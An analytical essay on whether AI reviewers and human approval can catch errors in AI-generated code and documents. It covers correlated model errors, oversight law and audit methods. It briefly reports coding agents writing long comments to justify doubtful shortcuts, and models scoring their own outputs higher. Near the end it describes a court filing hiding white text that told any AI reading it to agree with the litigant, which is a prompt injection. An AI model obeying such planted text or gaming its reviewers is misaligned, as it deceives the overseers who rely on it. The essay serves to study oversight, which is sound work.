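To decide whether an AI reviewer can replace a human one, a team needs to know what share of real defects it finds and what share of sound changes it wrongly flags. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 changes contain a defect. An AI reviewer that flags 80 per cent of the defective changes and 10 per cent of the sound ones will issue 40 correct warnings and 95 false ones. About seven in ten of its warnings are then wrong, and a busy developer may start dismissing them all. The absence of a warning would still be informative, because only about 1.2 per cent of the changes it did not flag would have a defect, compared with 5 per cent of all changes.

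Those rates are invented, and good measured ones are scarce. He and colleagues note that researchers are only beginning to evaluate automated reviewers. Their figure of 84 per cent is the share of pull requests an AI tool reviewed, not the share of defects it caught. The earlier finding that developers in open-source projects adopted human suggestions more often than AI ones doesn't show how many defects the tools caught either. Developers may reject a correct warning or accept a pointless one, particularly if accepting is the quickest way to close the comment.

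Code review also spreads knowledge of the code, which a catch rate would not measure. When a colleague reads a change, two people understand it. If one agent writes the code and another approves it, perhaps nobody does, even if the reviewing agent finds every defect. The team would then find this out when the program fails and someone has to repair it.

### Two checks that miss the same errors

Many teams would answer that a defect has to get past tests, an AI reviewer and perhaps a second AI reviewer. These checks give less protection together if they miss the same defects.

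Suppose two reviewers each miss 10 per cent of defects. Of 1,000 defects, the first misses 100. If the second reviewer's mistakes are independent of the first's, it misses 10 of those 100, or 1 per cent of the total. But if it misses 60 per cent of what the first missed, 60 defects remain, or 6 per cent of the total.

The team cannot detect the difference by testing each reviewer separately, because the second reviewer catches 90 per cent of the 1,000 defects in both cases. In the correlated case, it misses 60 of the 100 difficult defects and only 40 of the other 900. A buyer who multiplied the two advertised miss rates would expect 1 per cent of defects to get through, but 6 per cent would.

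Adding a weaker check can therefore leave fewer defects than adding a stronger one. A colleague who misses half of all defects, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, would leave 5 per cent of defects after the first AI review. The second AI, which catches 90 per cent when tested alone, leaves 6 per cent. Real colleagues will not be fully independent of the AI, because some defects are hard for everyone to find. The experiments on anchoring suggest that a colleague who reads the AI's clean report first may become less independent.

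Language models are likely to make similar mistakes because developers train them on much of the same public text and code, using similar methods. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

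This 60 per cent measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, whereas the 60 per cent in the worked example is the chance that the second model is wrong when the first is. The questions also did not involve code review. But the result undermines the common assumption that a second model from another supplier provides an independent opinion. A team can measure the figure it needs by giving both reviewers the same set of known defects and counting how many both miss.

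A model that reviews its own code may also be biased towards it. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models such as GPT-4 tended to score their own summaries above other writers' summaries that people considered equally good. Models that were better at recognising their own writing preferred it more strongly. This differs from sycophancy because a model may favour familiar work even when there is no user to please. The experiment used older models and news summaries, so it doesn't show whether, or how strongly, current models favour their own code.

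Tests are usually less likely than a second AI reviewer to miss the same faults as the first, because running the program can expose faults in code that looks correct. This advantage shrinks if the same agent wrote the code and the tests, because it could, for example, misread a tax rule and repeat the mistake in both.

### The Bun port

The most impressive case for automated checking is the rewriting of Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI agents to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that the original had 535,496 lines of Zig and estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. The agents took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at the model's public prices. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made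 the model, so he has an interest in the project's success.

He wanted a different language because the human-written version kept producing memory errors, such as using memory after the program had released it. His team already ran memory checks on every change and fed the program unusual inputs day and night, but the errors continued. Rust's compiler, which turns the code into a working program, automatically rejects many of these errors, though in about 4 per cent of the new code the programmer is responsible for preventing some of them. Better human review might also have helped the old version, but years of review had not been enough.

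About 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy translated a file, two others reviewed the result, and another applied their corrections. In the reviews Sumner illustrates, the reviewer saw only the changed code, with none of the author's reasoning, and was told to assume the code was wrong. For the initial translation, reviewers also had to check that each new file behaved like the old one.

In one case, the new code called a library to close a connection, then released memory that the library would still need when it closed the connection a moment later. The code compiled and looked plausible, but the AI reviewer spotted that the library would use the released memory and then try to release it again. A model can therefore find a serious fault in code written by another copy of the same model. However, Sumner picked this example from the successes, so it doesn't show how many faults both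 copies missed.

The tests were a more independent check. Bun's existing suite had about 60,000 tests, which made more than a million comparisons between actual and expected results. The developers had written it in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so the same tests worked on both the Zig and Rust versions. The agents' code had to pass tests written for the old program, and Sumner reports that the agents did not skip or delete any. He also confirmed by hand that the tests were running before he merged just over a million new lines.

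Even then, 19 known faults that were not in the old version got through, and the team has since fixed them. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, for example, the program always runs an instruction placed inside an `assert` check. Rust leaves out the similar `debug_assert!` check and any instruction inside it when it builds the version for users. Two copies of one model might well both miss this kind of error when comparing the old and new lines, though human reviewers could easily miss it too.

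Nineteen faults in a million lines is very few, but the count includes only those found by early July, less than two months after the merge. Later evidence is encouraging. On 19 July the programmer Simon Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files inside his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and concluded that the new version of Bun was already running on millions of devices (Willison, 2026). If it had been badly broken, many users would have noticed quickly.

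Sumner did not read every line, and probably nobody could have. Human judgement went mostly into the process and the tests. He spent about three hours planning the translation with Claude, tried it on three files before starting on the other 1,445, and watched the agents for most of the 11 days. When they began writing long comments to justify doubtful shortcuts, he told the reviewers to reject any code that needed such a comment. He also kept the new code close to the old so that his team could still maintain it.

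Few projects can check their work this well, because Bun already existed and the new version was supposed to do the same things. A government agency that translates an old benefits calculator into a modern language could do something similar by running both versions on last year's claims and investigating every difference in the payments. A new benefit would have no earlier version to compare with, so somebody would have to read the law and work out what the program should pay before a test could check the result.

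## Is it enough to require a human to approve the output?

Bun's agents had an existing set of tests to pass. Hardly any official report or decision has such tests, so organisations usually rely on the simpler safeguard of requiring a named person to approve the model's output before anyone acts on it.

There are good reasons to require human approval. A person can bring context the model lacked, such as a caseworker's memory that a claimant's employer has falsified its rotas before. A person can also be held responsible if the decision turns out badly. And a person can refuse, so a sergeant who finds a case summary unfair can send it back even before working out which sentence is wrong. But a signature alone secures only the responsibility, because someone who hasn't read a document can still take the blame for it but can't add context or find a reason to reject it.

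### The rule in law

The EU's AI Act has one of the most detailed requirements for human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. Suppliers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output and decide "in any particular situation, not to use the high-risk AI system". The article also mentions automation bias, which it describes as a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". For systems that identify people remotely, such as facial recognition in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this two-person check for police and border control.

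The wording on automation bias requires only that overseers can "remain aware" of the tendency, so it is weaker than it looks. The pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire message knew that the message alone wasn't enough to justify doing so, and nearly all of them acted on it anyway. A separate provision, on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support. It doesn't mention time, though a court might decide that support includes it.

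None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for systems in listed fields, including law enforcement, but an amending law postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for those systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) points out that not every AI system in these fields counts as high-risk. An office assistant that drafts a police briefing could therefore fall outside Article 14.

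British data protection law gives people extra protection when nobody was properly involved in a decision about them, but it does not require a person in every decision. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The *Data Protection Act 2018* has applied the same test in full to the police since 5 February 2026. If a solely automated police decision significantly harms someone, the force must tell that person about it and let them comment, contest it and have a human step in. A force can withhold these safeguards to protect an investigation, for example, but somebody must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. Ministers can make regulations about which kinds of case count as having meaningful human involvement.

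A public body can avoid these extra duties by adding a human approver, which gives it a reason to describe a cursory check as meaningful. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, tries to prevent this in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The guidance requires human involvement to be "active and not just a token gesture". The reviewer must be trained to understand the system, have the authority to change the decision, consider the relevant data, and act before the decision takes effect. An official who reads only a model's summary of a claim would arguably fail that test, because the relevant data are in the file.

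The ICO also wants this review for every decision and says spot checks are not enough. That is a sensible test of whether a person took a particular decision, but it can leave reviewers with too little time for each one. In the earlier example of 1,000 drafts, a careful check of only the 100 unusual ones left fewer errors than the old system of checking everything. A council that checked only those 100 would have to treat the other 900 as solely automated if they were significant decisions about people.

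The ICO's consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and a statutory code is not expected to take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The test covers only decisions about individuals, so it probably would not have applied to the West Midlands report on football supporters or to Deloitte's review of an IT system.

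Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, requires US federal agencies to ensure "human oversight, intervention, and accountability" for high-impact AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to comply, and their chief AI officers can waive the requirement in some cases. Spatola adds that Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are developing their own rules, which include human review, inventories and impact assessments.

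Regulators can punish an organisation for leaving humans out of its decisions. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for unlawful automated decisions to suspend and deactivate drivers' accounts, according to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026). Uber has appealed. It would be much harder to prove that a human reviewer was present but did not really review the decisions.

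### Green's case against the rule

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. He argues that people can't reliably provide the oversight that any of these policies require, and that the policies make flawed systems look acceptable.

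His evidence for the first claim includes research on automation bias and examples of how officials used real systems. London police using live facial recognition judged three times as many of its matches to be correct as actually were. American judges often overrode risk-assessment algorithms, frequently to detain defendants whom the algorithm had recommended for release. Some were also harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explanations of an algorithm's output, which policymakers often recommend, sometimes made people trust wrong advice more.

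The second claim is that the rule lets organisations use algorithms whose accuracy is in doubt. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, an algorithm that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court doubted its accuracy but allowed judges to consider its scores if they also used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because if the score isn't allowed to change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it is, the court's doubts about its accuracy still matter.

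He also argues that the rule shifts blame to junior staff. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. The investigators could have done better, but they hadn't chosen the system. The police chief called the case "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although by his own account the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

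Green's survey predates the spread of language models in government, and most of his evidence concerns scores and predictions. Some of that evidence also depends on what counts as a mistake. A judge who detains someone despite a low score may be considering something the algorithm leaves out, although that would hardly explain why Black defendants were treated more harshly than others with the same score. Green also acknowledges a counterexample from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. They could compare the score with the original referral, but a person approving a finished summary may not have the source material to check it against.

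The evidence does not show that human oversight always fails. Green calls it an open question to what extent better design could improve oversight, and he doesn't want governments to let algorithms decide alone. He argues that an agency should have evidence that its reviewers can catch errors before it uses their oversight to justify a system it would otherwise consider unsafe. Junior staff are also not always the only people who face blame. The investigation into West Midlands Police includes its former chief constable.

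### Can a reviewer save time and still check the analysis?

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) makes a different argument, specifically about general-purpose AI, meaning AI built on large language models that can do many tasks from a prompt. The paper is a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, and it draws mainly on policing.

Older tools have a narrow task, such as estimating the risk that somebody will reoffend. Developers can measure how often such a tool is wrong. The tool calculates the score, and the officer who receives it doesn't have to check the calculation, only to decide whether the score makes sense given what else they know.

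A language model that writes an intelligence assessment does the officer's own job of selecting facts, weighing them and drawing conclusions, and the result reads like a colleague's work. Relins and Birks argue that to find an error in it, the reviewer must already know the correct analysis or work it out independently. In the first case the model's version was unnecessary, and in the second the reviewer repeats the work it was supposed to save. They conclude that an organisation saves time only to the extent that it relaxes oversight, and that policies promising both time savings and full oversight are incoherent.

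The argument is strongest where the analysis takes much longer than the writing. Suppose that an analyst normally spends three hours reading a case file and one hour writing an assessment. A model produces the draft in a few minutes. If the analyst still reads the whole file and then spends 20 minutes comparing it with the draft, the job takes about three hours and 20 minutes. The model has saved 40 minutes, or 17 per cent. In general, if *a* is the time for the analysis, *w* the time for writing, *g* the time to get a draft and *k* the time to check it, then

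time saved = (a + w) − (g + k)

When a full check repeats the analysis, *k* is at least as large as *a*, so the saving can't exceed *w*. The argument that there is no saving is therefore slightly too strong, since there can be a small one. But if a manager expects the whole job to take an hour, the analyst would have to skip more than two hours of checking.

The Manchester and Colorado trials found no significant time saving, which fits this account, but neither trial can show that the time that could have been saved was spent on thorough checking.

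The weakest step in this argument is the claim that a reviewer needs the correct analysis to find an error. People can often see that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. For example, the identical contract values in the Veterans Affairs list were obviously wrong even to someone who hadn't looked up any of the real values.

The model's work can still be useful when a reviewer could have done the analysis alone. Two of the adjudicators in Colorado said the tool often suggested topics they would have missed. An organisation that makes its staff do their own analysis and then compare it with the model's may get better work, even if it saves no time.

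Relins and Birks also used Claude and ChatGPT to copy-edit their paper and criticise its argument, and state that they reviewed and approved every edit. This is consistent with their argument, because they say only that human review is incoherent for many of the tasks proposed for these models. Copy-editing is a good example of a task their argument doesn't cover, because a writer can quickly tell whether an edit has changed the meaning of their own sentence.

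### The cost of finding different errors

Checking an answer can take far less time than producing it. It takes a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but only seconds to check that 83 and 97 do. A lawyer might spend an hour finding a court case that supports an argument, while a colleague could confirm in a minute that the case exists, though other errors can't be checked so quickly.

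| Error in a draft | What would reveal it | Cost compared with doing the work |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | Looking it up | Much lower |
| Wrong figure | The original record, or a fresh calculation | Usually lower |
| Real source that does not support the claim | Reading the relevant passage | Lower if the draft says where to look |
| Missing fact | Reading all the source material | Close to the cost of the analysis |
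| Misleading emphasis | Reading all the material and judging what matters | Close to the cost of the analysis, and reviewers may disagree |

West Midlands Police made errors at both ends of this table. A reviewer could have caught the invented match against West Ham by checking a list of Maccabi's past fixtures, without any intelligence work. Other errors are harder to find because, as Relins and Birks write, "no single element need be wrong for the whole to mislead". To see that the report gave a one-sided picture of the violence in Amsterdam, a reviewer had to read the Dutch accounts and notice what the report had left out.

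Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, identifies further work that reviewers must do before any of these checks. They have to decide whether each sentence of a model's text states a fact, an inference or an opinion, because each needs a different kind of check. A reviewer of a thermometer reading, by contrast, already knows that it is a temperature. "The group is likely to return" could be a police officer's judgement from the file or the model's own guess.

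Reviewers may do only the easiest checks. Spatola cites a related Stanford analysis, which found that explanations of a system's output reduce excessive reliance mainly when engaging with the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided, and when people have a reason to make the effort. Linking each claim in a draft to a page number makes it easier for reviewers to check what the draft includes, but doesn't help them check the pages that the model didn't use.

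An organisation could require rigorous review only when the stakes are high. Relins and Birks object that nobody can reliably sort documents this way in advance. A summary of an incident report looks like clerical work until a supervisor uses it to decide whether a child is at risk. This is a serious problem for a rule based on document types, but less so for one based on decisions. A police force could require the supervisor to open the original report before deciding about the child, however low the stakes seemed when the summary was written. This would work only if the original were easy to find and the supervisor had time to read it.

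### Lawyers who sign for their citations

Court filings are a good test of whether personal responsibility makes people check a model's output. Lawyers must answer to the court for the documents they sign, and they can look up a case in minutes. The other side also has a strong reason to expose a false citation. If responsibility alone were enough in any field, invented cases should be extremely rare in court filings.

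In June 2025 the High Court in London dealt with two such failures together in *Ayinde*. In the first, a barrister acting for a man in a housing dispute with a London council had cited five cases that did not exist. In the second, an £89 million claim against a bank, filings cited 45 cases, 18 of which did not exist. The solicitor had relied on his client's legal research. The court referred lawyers in both cases to their regulators and warned that lawyers who file false citations may face proceedings for contempt of court. It also concluded that guidance alone was not enough to stop the problem.

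A month later, Anna Manasco, a federal judge in Alabama, removed three lawyers from *Johnson v. Dunn*. One of them had added citations from ChatGPT to draft motions without checking them, and colleagues had put their names on the motions. Manasco reasoned that if fines and public embarrassment were effective deterrents, there would not be so many earlier cases to cite.

By late 2025 a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 decisions worldwide in which a court had dealt with material apparently invented by AI. Many of the filings came from people without a lawyer, who have no professional licence to lose. The total doesn't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI and checked properly. Five hundred failures would be about one in 200 if there were 100,000 such filings, or about one in 20,000 if there were 10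 million. The count also leaves out any false citation that nobody noticed.

The continuing cases show that liability does not guarantee that lawyers will check their citations, but they might check much less if nobody could punish them. To find out, researchers would need to look up the citations in a random sample of filings from before and after a court introduced tougher penalties.

In academic publishing, the total number of accepted papers is known, so researchers can estimate how often peer reviewers approve papers with invented references. According to Naito, about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at two computer science conferences, NeurIPS and USENIX Security, contained at least two references that a model had probably invented. Conference reviewers are usually anonymous volunteers who judge the research and may never look at the references, so the rate for lawyers could be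 much lower.

Making reviewers responsible for the output also doesn't give them more time to check it. Naito cites research on American patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. After promotion they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. These were experienced officials whose job was to reject bad applications. Naito argues that review becomes nominal once the time needed to check every item stays above the time reviewers have. If that workload grows by 30 per cent a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays the problem by only 2.6 years. The paper is theoretical and its growth rates are assumptions. It also concerns places where anybody can submit work, such as courts and patent offices, whereas an agency that generates its own drafts can choose to generate fewer.

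A reviewer can catch every error in an AI draft and still not prevent harm if the uncorrected version is submitted. In *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, Hopkins, who works in the British public sector, describes a Florida lawyer who told an appeal court that he had found the invented cases in an AI draft and prepared a corrected version. The court received the uncorrected draft.

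Hopkins also describes *Arbuckle v Tanner*, in which AI-generated court transcripts carried the name and signature of a real transcriber who had never seen them. The opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript, found 39 discrepancies, and contacted the transcriber. Reading the false transcript more carefully would probably have revealed little. Hopkins wants organisations to count the time spent on this kind of checking. If a tool saves ten minutes of drafting but an experienced colleague spends 15 minutes checking the result, the organisation has lost five minutes and moved the work to someone whose time may be scarcer.

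### Compared with what?

Defenders of human approval can fairly reply that critics compare it with a standard of review that never existed. Unaided human decisions can be poor too, as the high estimated error rate in refusals of US food assistance shows. If a model's draft and a quick human check together produce fewer serious errors than people did before, the public is better off, even if the check is poor.

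Naito rejects this reply for fields where a single error can be disastrous, because he thinks the number of serious failures is what matters there, and that number can rise even as the error rate falls. An office that produces 1,000 documents with errors in 6 per cent releases 60 faulty ones. If a model helps it produce 3,000 with errors in 3 per cent, it releases 90. The objection is good when the extra documents are of little use, such as speculative lawsuits. It is much weaker when they are decisions on benefit claims that would otherwise have waited months, since each claimant's risk of an error has halved and more people have an answer.

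The dispute is partly about facts that an organisation could measure. It would need to give the same cases to people working without AI under the usual supervision and to people approving a model's drafts. It should also keep some of the model's drafts unreviewed, because it can measure the effect of approval only by comparing approved drafts with unreviewed ones. Suppose that serious errors remain in 6 per cent of documents written without AI, 9 per cent of unreviewed drafts and 5 per cent of approved drafts. Approved drafts then have fewer serious errors than documents written without AI, because of the reviewers. If 8.8 per cent of approved drafts still had serious errors, the reviewers would be adding almost nothing. If approved drafts had a rate of 5 per cent but unreviewed drafts only 4 per cent, the reviewers would be making the drafts worse, which Green's evidence on harmful overrides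 suggests can happen.

The cases should include known omissions and misleading emphasis as well as invented sources. Otherwise, the results will overstate how well reviewers perform when they do only the easy checks. Everyone should work to their normal deadlines, and the recorded time should include the supervisor's. The test also needs repeating after several months, when staff have got used to the tool. The Colorado benefits trial came closest to this design, but it had no planted errors, so it could not measure how many mistakes got through.

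## Which oversight practices have been proposed, and do they work?

Few organisations have run a test like that on their own reviewers. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of AI in investigations that draw on public sources, calls human oversight the "most proposed and least evaluated component" of responsible practice in its field. The only directly relevant evidence it identifies is that ten expert reviewers judged deceptive reports about cyber threats to be genuine as often as they did authentic ones.

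Proposals for better oversight address four problems. Reviewers may adopt the model's view before forming their own, stop paying attention, be unable to trace a claim, or receive a draft for a task that nobody should have given to a model. Solving one problem may not solve the others. For example, links to sources don't help a supervisor who has no time to open them.

### Protecting independent judgement

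The most common proposal is that reviewers read the evidence and write down a provisional answer with their main reasons before they open the model's version. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that such steps reduce automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations of the AI's answer do. But it cites an experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric assessments of violence risk, in which three such steps failed, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking.

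*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that directly compared doctors who saw a language model's opinion before giving their own with doctors who saw it afterwards. Seventy US doctors worked on difficult written cases with an assistant based on GPT-4. Those who saw the assistant's opinion first scored 85 per cent on average. Those who committed to their own answers first scored 75 per cent before consulting it and 82 per cent after. The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9 per cent better, a difference less likely to be due to chance.

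Recording a view first therefore brought no benefit here when cases with right and wrong advice are combined. One likely reason is that the assistant scored 87 per cent alone, so doctors who kept their own answers often kept worse ones. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* similarly reports that clinicians tended to anchor on the diagnosis they had made unassisted. Forming a provisional view protects a reviewer from a wrong draft, but it can also lead them to keep their own mistake when the draft is correct.

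The assistant, too, may have anchored on the answers that doctors in the second group pasted into it along with the case. It was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that it did not always do so. This is another reason for an office to withhold its own view from the model.

Committing to an answer first took the doctors about a minute longer per case (688 seconds against 631), a difference that was not statistically significant. Doing this with a 90-page file would take much longer, because the reviewer has to read enough of it to form an opinion.

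Recording a person's own view before they see the AI's answer is useful even if it doesn't improve the decision. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that common measures of reliance don't distinguish people who followed the AI from people who already agreed with it. If an organisation has the first answers on file, it can count how many changed. Everett and colleagues could see that doctors' scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they consulted the assistant. The record is worthless, though, if staff read the AI's draft first and then enter a view to match it.

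Another proposal is to require reviewers to give reasons when they agree with a model's suggestion as well as when they override it. If only overrides need a written justification, agreeing is the quickest way to finish, and people correct wrong suggestions less often when correcting them takes extra effort. Such a rule would also miss officials who accept whatever confirms their suspicions. The reason should refer to evidence outside the model's draft, such as "the lease confirms the rent on page 4", and a comment like "the draft is clear and well argued" should not count.

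No study described here has tested that exact rule with language models, but there is evidence on similar rules. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues, in which people relied less on AI suggestions if they had to consider why a suggestion might be wrong. Participants often found the most effective versions frustrating.

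In one experiment, 214 people used AI for writing tasks and received a plan along with each draft. Some had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to say how the result would change if a key step were different, some did both, and the rest did neither. The question about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to people's mental effort. Asking both questions may not have helped, and may even have done harm. Participants thought the what-if question was more helpful than the one about assumptions, so an office that chose between the two by asking its staff would probably choose the wrong one. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites further evidence that questions prompting people to reason about a language model's answer can help them spot flawed claims in it.

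Written reasons can become a formality within weeks. Staff find a sentence that nobody queries and paste it into every form, or ask the model to write one. Doing this would be riskier for staff if a supervisor occasionally asked them to show the evidence behind a reason.

Neither practice does much to counter a bias the reviewer had from the start. To address that bias, an organisation can assign someone to argue against the conclusion. This person gets the sources and enough time to build the best opposing case, and the author has to answer it in writing. At West Midlands Police, an officer with this job would have had a reason to raise the Community Security Trust's account of the violence in Amsterdam, which the force already had on file.

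The evidence for assigned opponents is thin, and none of the evidence here involves a person arguing against a model's draft. A model could do the job for almost no money, and Okumura's models did find problems when he asked them to reconsider, but every one of his cases had a problem to find. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), participants predicted people's incomes or whether defendants would reoffend, with recommendations from an AI model. Adding a language model's written analysis did not significantly change their accuracy or their reliance on the recommendations. That analysis was not written as an opposing case, so the result is only indirectly relevant, but it suggests that giving people more to read does not necessarily make them think more.

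A human opponent has to know the subject and may need an hour. When this practice fails, it is usually because everyone treats the opponent as someone playing a part. The opponent raises one mild objection, the author answers it in a line, and the memo goes forward with a note that it has survived challenge. An opponent with the authority to send the memo back is harder to ignore.

### Keeping reviewers attentive

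A limit on workload is the simplest way to give reviewers time. Naito expresses it as

V × L ≤ C

where *V* is the number of items that arrive in a period, *L* is the time a proper review of each one takes, and *C* is the reviewers' available time. A sergeant who has two hours a day for reports that need 15 minutes each can review eight. If 12 arrive, either four wait or each gets ten minutes.

The number of items is a poor measure of reviewers' workload. Naito contrasts a ten-page patent application that makes three claims with a 120-page one that makes 50 claims and cites 80 references. He proposes estimating workload from features like these, which a computer can count, and capping the total that reviewers accept. His simulation suggests that this would postpone overload by a median of three years compared with only adding and training reviewers. But the inputs were his assumptions, and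 in most runs the advantage disappeared if the cap's effect faded within about six years.

Patent examiners searched less when they had fewer hours, which is good evidence that time matters, though they were not reviewing a model's work. A cap costs money or causes delay, and delay harms people waiting for benefits. Managers can also meet the cap without giving reviewers enough time, by setting *L*, the time allowed per review, too low. Twenty reports in two hours are within capacity if *L* is six minutes, so someone should check the allowance by timing a few reviews in which the reviewer opens the sources.

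Reviewers who have enough time may still not pay attention, especially when errors are rare. Airport screeners face the same problem because few bags contain weapons. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people looked at fewer objects in each image and found a smaller share of targets when targets were rare, for example in 2 per cent of images rather than 50 per cent. Many airports therefore use software that inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags. Screeners learn how they did, and at many European airports anyone who misses too many of the inserted weapons has to retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

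Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that screeners at one European airport detected 88 per cent of the planted threats. This figure is reassuring only if the planted threats look like real ones, so the researchers asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the images. They judged that 24 per cent had visible flaws, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and that 26 per cent showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. About a third had at least one of these problems. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the system still serves its purpose, but warn that screeners could start to look for the flaws instead of the weapons.

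Axon's planted alibi involving a time loop is much easier to spot than a realistic error, such as a missing "not", a figure from the wrong year or an omitted objection. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* describes a 2025 exercise at Carnegie Mellon University that used errors closer to these. Experienced officers edited prewritten reports that contained invented facts, omissions and events in the wrong order. They missed many of the errors, including a false statement that a suspect had been holding a knife. The officers had no training in editing AI-generated text, and no real case depended on the reports. The memo doesn't give the share of errors they caught.

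Planted errors can therefore reveal weak review, but no study described here shows whether they make people review documents better afterwards. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) proposes planting errors among labels written by a language model and rewarding the people who find them. The reward is sensible because, as *Is That Clear?* notes, people rely on AI less uncritically when checking is more worthwhile. However, people in the airport research raised fewer false alarms when targets were rare, so planting errors more often may lead reviewers to object to sound work more often.

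Planted errors can also be used to estimate how many real errors reviewers missed. Suppose reviewers catch 15 of 20 planted errors (75 per cent) and find 12 real ones in the same documents. If the real errors were equally hard to spot, there were about 16 of them, so about four remain. With only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 51 to 91 per cent. If the planted errors were easier to spot than the real ones, more than four remain.

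A planted error that stays in a police report could help convict someone. It is safer to plant errors in copies of closed cases and mix the copies into the reviewer's normal queue, as long as the system cannot release them.

Random audits measure what gets through after approval. Somebody who had no part in the original work draws a random sample of approved items and checks each against its sources. If a share *p* of all approved items contain an error, the chance that a sample of *n* includes at least one is

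P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5 per cent of items contain an error, a random sample of 60 has about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of including at least one of them. This chance depends much more on the size of the sample than on the number of approved items, so a sample of 60 is nearly as informative for 50,000 reports as for 5,000.

The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every error. An auditor who recognises only 70 per cent of them has about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one. A sample of 60 is also better for detecting a problem than for measuring how common it is. If the auditor finds three faulty items, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 14 per cent. The organisation would need a sample of 299 to have the same 95 per cent chance of detecting a problem that affects only 1 per cent of items.

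An audit of 60 items takes 20 hours at 20 minutes each. According to a Federation of American Scientists memo, police in Boulder, Colorado, tried a monthly audit of AI-generated reports against video, and Oklahoma City's police tried comparing AI-generated reports with officer-written ones. The memo gives no results for either. An audit becomes a formality when managers choose the files, or when the auditor checks that each form is signed but never watches the recording. An audit also comes too late for the people whose cases are sampled, so it cannot replace a check before an arrest or a refusal of benefits.

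### Making claims checkable

Linking each claim in a draft to its source can greatly shorten the reviewer's search. To be useful, the link has to lead to the relevant passage, not just to a long report. The reviewer then checks whether the passage supports the claim as written. The draft should also mark inferences, so that reviewers don't look for a sentence that states them.

*AI Watchdog* cites research in which users were better at checking and correcting a data analysis when the AI divided it into editable steps and assumptions. Links can also help users check an answer, but only if they open them, and a page full of unopened links can still look well researched. Dermatologists who thought a citation supported CORA's wrong answer were more likely to abandon their own correct one.

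Links don't show omissions either, so a reviewer also needs a list of the documents that the model received but did not cite. Even then, the reviewer may not see the same text that the model received. Hopkins describes a Connecticut case, *Elliott v New York Bariatric Group*, in which a litigant hid tiny white text on a white background in his court filings. Most of it instructed any AI system that processed the filings to agree with him. It had no effect because the court was not using AI to decide the matter. But a reviewer who opened such a filing to check a claim would see an ordinary document, so an office should keep the text that the model received.

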